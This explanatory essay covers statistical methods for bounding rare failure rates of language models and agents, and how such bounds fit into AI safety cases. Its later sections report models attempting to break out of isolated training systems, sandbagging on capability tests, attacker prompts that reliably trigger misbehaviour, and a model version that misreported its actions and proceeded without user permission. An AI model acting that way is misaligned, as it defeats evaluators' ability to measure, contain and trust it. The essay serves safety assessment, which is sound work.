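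The last row requires few tests mainly because of the initial belief. Before any testing, that belief already gives a lower probability of 0.89 for the 1,000-task run, so the 500 tests only have to raise it to 0.95. With an initial belief of 50% instead of 90%, the two requirements rise to about 32,700 and 6,200 tests. The belief is also ten times stricter than the claim it helps to establish. Justifying it by testing alone, with a 90% Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.00001, would take about 230,000 tests without a failure. Conservative inference therefore saves tests only for an assessor who already has strong evidence of another kind.

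### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined how far testing can go for systems that must almost never fail. Their best-known case is software for civil aircraft, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. An assessor with no strong prior belief who has watched a system run for t hours without a failure can give only about an even chance that it will run for another t hours without one. To give an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, she would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The imprecise beta model with s = 1 leads to the same conclusion, since n / (n + m) is one half when m equals n.

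Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practice, experience with earlier products and formal proof, and found that none of it could close such a large gap.

Conservative inference gives the limit in another form. In the worst case, where all the unfavourable probability lies just above b, n clean tests can multiply the odds that q is at most b by no more than

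1 / (1 − b)^n

For 300 tests and b = 0.01, this factor is about 20, so the tests are strong evidence. For b = 0.0001, it is 1.03, and an assessor who starts with even odds ends with a probability below 51%. For b = 10^−9, the tests leave her confidence practically unchanged. Salako and Muhammad accept this consequence and expect the assessor's initial beliefs to influence such assessments strongly. They think it would be useful for further work to find situations where those beliefs can be justified.

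The limit applies to evidence from complete runs that either pass or fail. A developer can learn more from a language model's run than whether it passed, because the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it might produce next.

### Certain lower bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's token probabilities to bound how often it gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. All possible answers form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The full tree is far too large to search, but the total probability of the harmful answers found in any part of it is a lower bound, because the rest of the tree can only add to that total.

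If a search finds two separate harmful answers with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.00005, the probability of harm is at least 0.00025. This bound is certain, unlike a confidence bound. To find harmful answers quickly, Nazeri and colleagues steer the search with a pattern in the model's internal activations that is associated with harm. If the pattern is misleading, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still valid.

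The guarantee assumes that the classifier labels answers correctly and that an answer that becomes harmful stays harmful however it continues. An assessor with bounds for several prompts could weight each bound by how often users send that prompt, then add the results to get a minimum for q. The assessor can use that minimum directly in an imprecise analysis by excluding every prior that puts probability below it. If the minimum exceeds the firm's target, the model misses the target under even the most favourable prior, and the firm can reject it. The minimum could also serve as the lowest possible failure rate that conservative inference needs to avoid collapsing to zero after one observed failure. It cannot justify accepting the model, because that requires an upper bound, for which Nazeri and colleagues still rely on ordinary sampling and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

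### Estimates from amplified failures

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further, to suppress a particular failure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often the failure still occurs. They measure how fine-tuning changed the token probabilities, then shift those probabilities in the opposite direction, beyond their values in the original model, until failures are common enough to count.

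In one example, a small model called Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. On the amplification scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1 and the original at 0. At 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers contained the flaw. The logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as amplification decreases, so

P(a) ≈ P(4.5) · e^((a − 4.5)g)

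where P(a) is the failure rate at level a and g is the slope. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that g at the measured level equals an average over the failed answers, which they can calculate from token probabilities they already have. They do not need a second batch.

The slope may not stay the same as far as −1. If g were 1.7, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be about 0.00001, and a slope 10% steeper would divide it by two and a half. The evidence for the method is therefore that 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method also requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which an outside assessor may not get.

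An amplified batch cannot count as 1,024 tests in the binomial formula, because the fine-tuned model did not produce the answers. An assessor can instead use the estimates' track record. If the new case resembles the 41 earlier ones, the imprecise beta model with s = 1 gives a lower probability of 37/42, or 0.88, that the next estimate will also be within a factor of three. An estimate of 0.00001 would then support an initial belief of 88% that q is at most 0.00003. From that belief, conservative inference needs about 13,500 tests without a failure for 95% confidence that q is at most 0.0001, less than half the Clopper–Pearson requirement.

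### Weighted ensembles and early stopping

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, redistribute sampling effort without changing the model's probabilities. They generate many answers to one prompt in parallel, pause at set points, and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They then copy answers in small groups and drop some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

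Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look ordinary and 2 look risky. After resampling there are 50 of each, and each risky answer has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If 5 of the risky answers turn out harmful, the estimate is 0.002. Continuing only the original two would probably have shown no harm.

The estimate is unbiased for any number of answers and any way of grouping them, so a poor grouping makes it noisier without shifting its average. This holds for one prompt and for whatever the automatic evaluator counts as harmful. But an unbiased estimate can still be zero most of the time and occasionally far too high. Because the estimate is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true value. An assessor could therefore divide the estimate by 20 to get a 95% lower bound on q, but an estimate of zero gives no upper bound.

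*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by working through a series of increasingly rare events, each about a tenth as likely as the last, and multiplying the probabilities from each step. Its guarantee is of the same kind but also holds if the assessor stops the calculation early. With 95% probability, the estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability, assuming that the estimates at each stage are not too high on average. Like the weighted ensemble's guarantee, this one limits overestimation, but a safety claim needs protection against underestimation.

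Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on small models with events as rare as one in a billion. Some methods often returned zero for the rarest events. Of the two strongest methods, one was more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The other tended to overestimate and did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. An assessor of serious failures might reasonably prefer the second, but a method that overestimates on average can still underestimate in a new case.

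### Agents that need several steps

Some dangerous tasks have several stages, and complete successes are too rare to count, so evaluators start an AI agent from a prepared state at each stage and check whether it passes. The counted event is again the agent's success, and a clean record means that it never passed a stage. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine what such a record shows about a long campaign of attempts.

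The answer depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Take four stages with ten failed attempts at each. If the agent passes every stage with the same probability p, all 40 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^40, which falls to 2.5% at p = 0.088. That is the upper bound on p with 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the probability of completing the task within B attempts is at most

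(B − 3) · p^4

This probability stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if a failure resets the agent's progress. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the probability exceeds 1% at the eleventh attempt. The same record therefore supports a campaign of 169 attempts under the first assumption but only 10 under the second.

The result holds even for an agent that changes its strategy between attempts, as long as its chance of passing a stage, whatever has happened before, never exceeds the chance measured from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the tests do not check it. An agent that learns from its failures could violate it.

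In an imprecise analysis, the assessor can also leave the rule for lost progress open. If she doesn't know whether the agent could save its progress, she has to use 10 attempts. She could also replace the single bound on p with a range for each stage, but the transport assumption would need its own evidence.

### A bound as part of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those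 for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

A bound on q can support one claim in such an argument, for example that a customer-support model fails on at most 7.2% of a firm's tasks. That was the combined bound after 300 tests with no observed failures, once the assessor had allowed for linked tests, missed failures and untested kinds of task. The limit assumed for each of these problems then becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. An auditor who doubts that the grader catches 80% of failures can recalculate the bound with 60% and see whether the conclusion still holds. With a single posterior, the auditor would also have to accept or replace the prior.

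Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model during training, so there is no fixed q for the binomial formula to estimate. A barrier around the model may stay the same for longer. OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the isolated systems in which it trains new ones. If 300 such attempts all failed, the set with s = 1 would give a lower probability of only 0.03 that another 10,000 attempts by the same models would also fail. A stronger model might still break out.

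Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements and end up giving companies a stamp of approval. The arithmetic of rare failures supports his first claim, since even a few thousand clean tests hardly change the odds that the failure rate is very low. A conservative bound can make such approval harder to obtain because it shows how much of the stated confidence comes from the initial belief. But it can't make that belief better founded, and a precise-looking number may impress readers who never check it.

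### Severity, adversaries and changed models

A bound on q limits how often failures occur but doesn't measure the harm they do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If one kind of failure would cost $100 billion, a bound of 0.0001 still allows an expected loss of $10 million per task. Reducing that to $1 would require a bound of 10^−11, which would take about 300 billion tests without a failure. For harm on this scale, the safety argument has to rest mainly on barriers that prevent a failure from causing the harm, and tests can only contribute evidence about each barrier.

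Adversaries undermine the operational profile. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually assess a system under stated conditions and in its intended use, without considering deliberate attacks. If one prompt in a million reliably makes a model misbehave, q is 0.000001 for random prompts but 1 for an attacker who has found that prompt. Wang and colleagues include attackers by assuming that they make up a share η of all users:

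q = (1 − η) · q_ordinary + η · q_attack

With η = 0.001 and no evidence about q_attack, the upper bound on q can't fall below 0.001. Because q is an average, it is a poor guide to the harm one determined attacker could do. The model can also make tests misleading by deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, which OpenAI's 2025 update lists among the risks the company is researching. If the model sandbagged on a test of dangerous abilities, finding none is weak evidence that it lacks them.

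A bound also applies only to the model version tested and the kinds of use the test covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. More runs of the old evaluations would have narrowed the bound without revealing these failures.

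New versions can also be worse. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about what it had done and more often went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. An assessor who had applied GPT-6 Astra's test results to GPT-6.1 Astra, assuming the new version would be no worse, would have been wrong about both behaviours.
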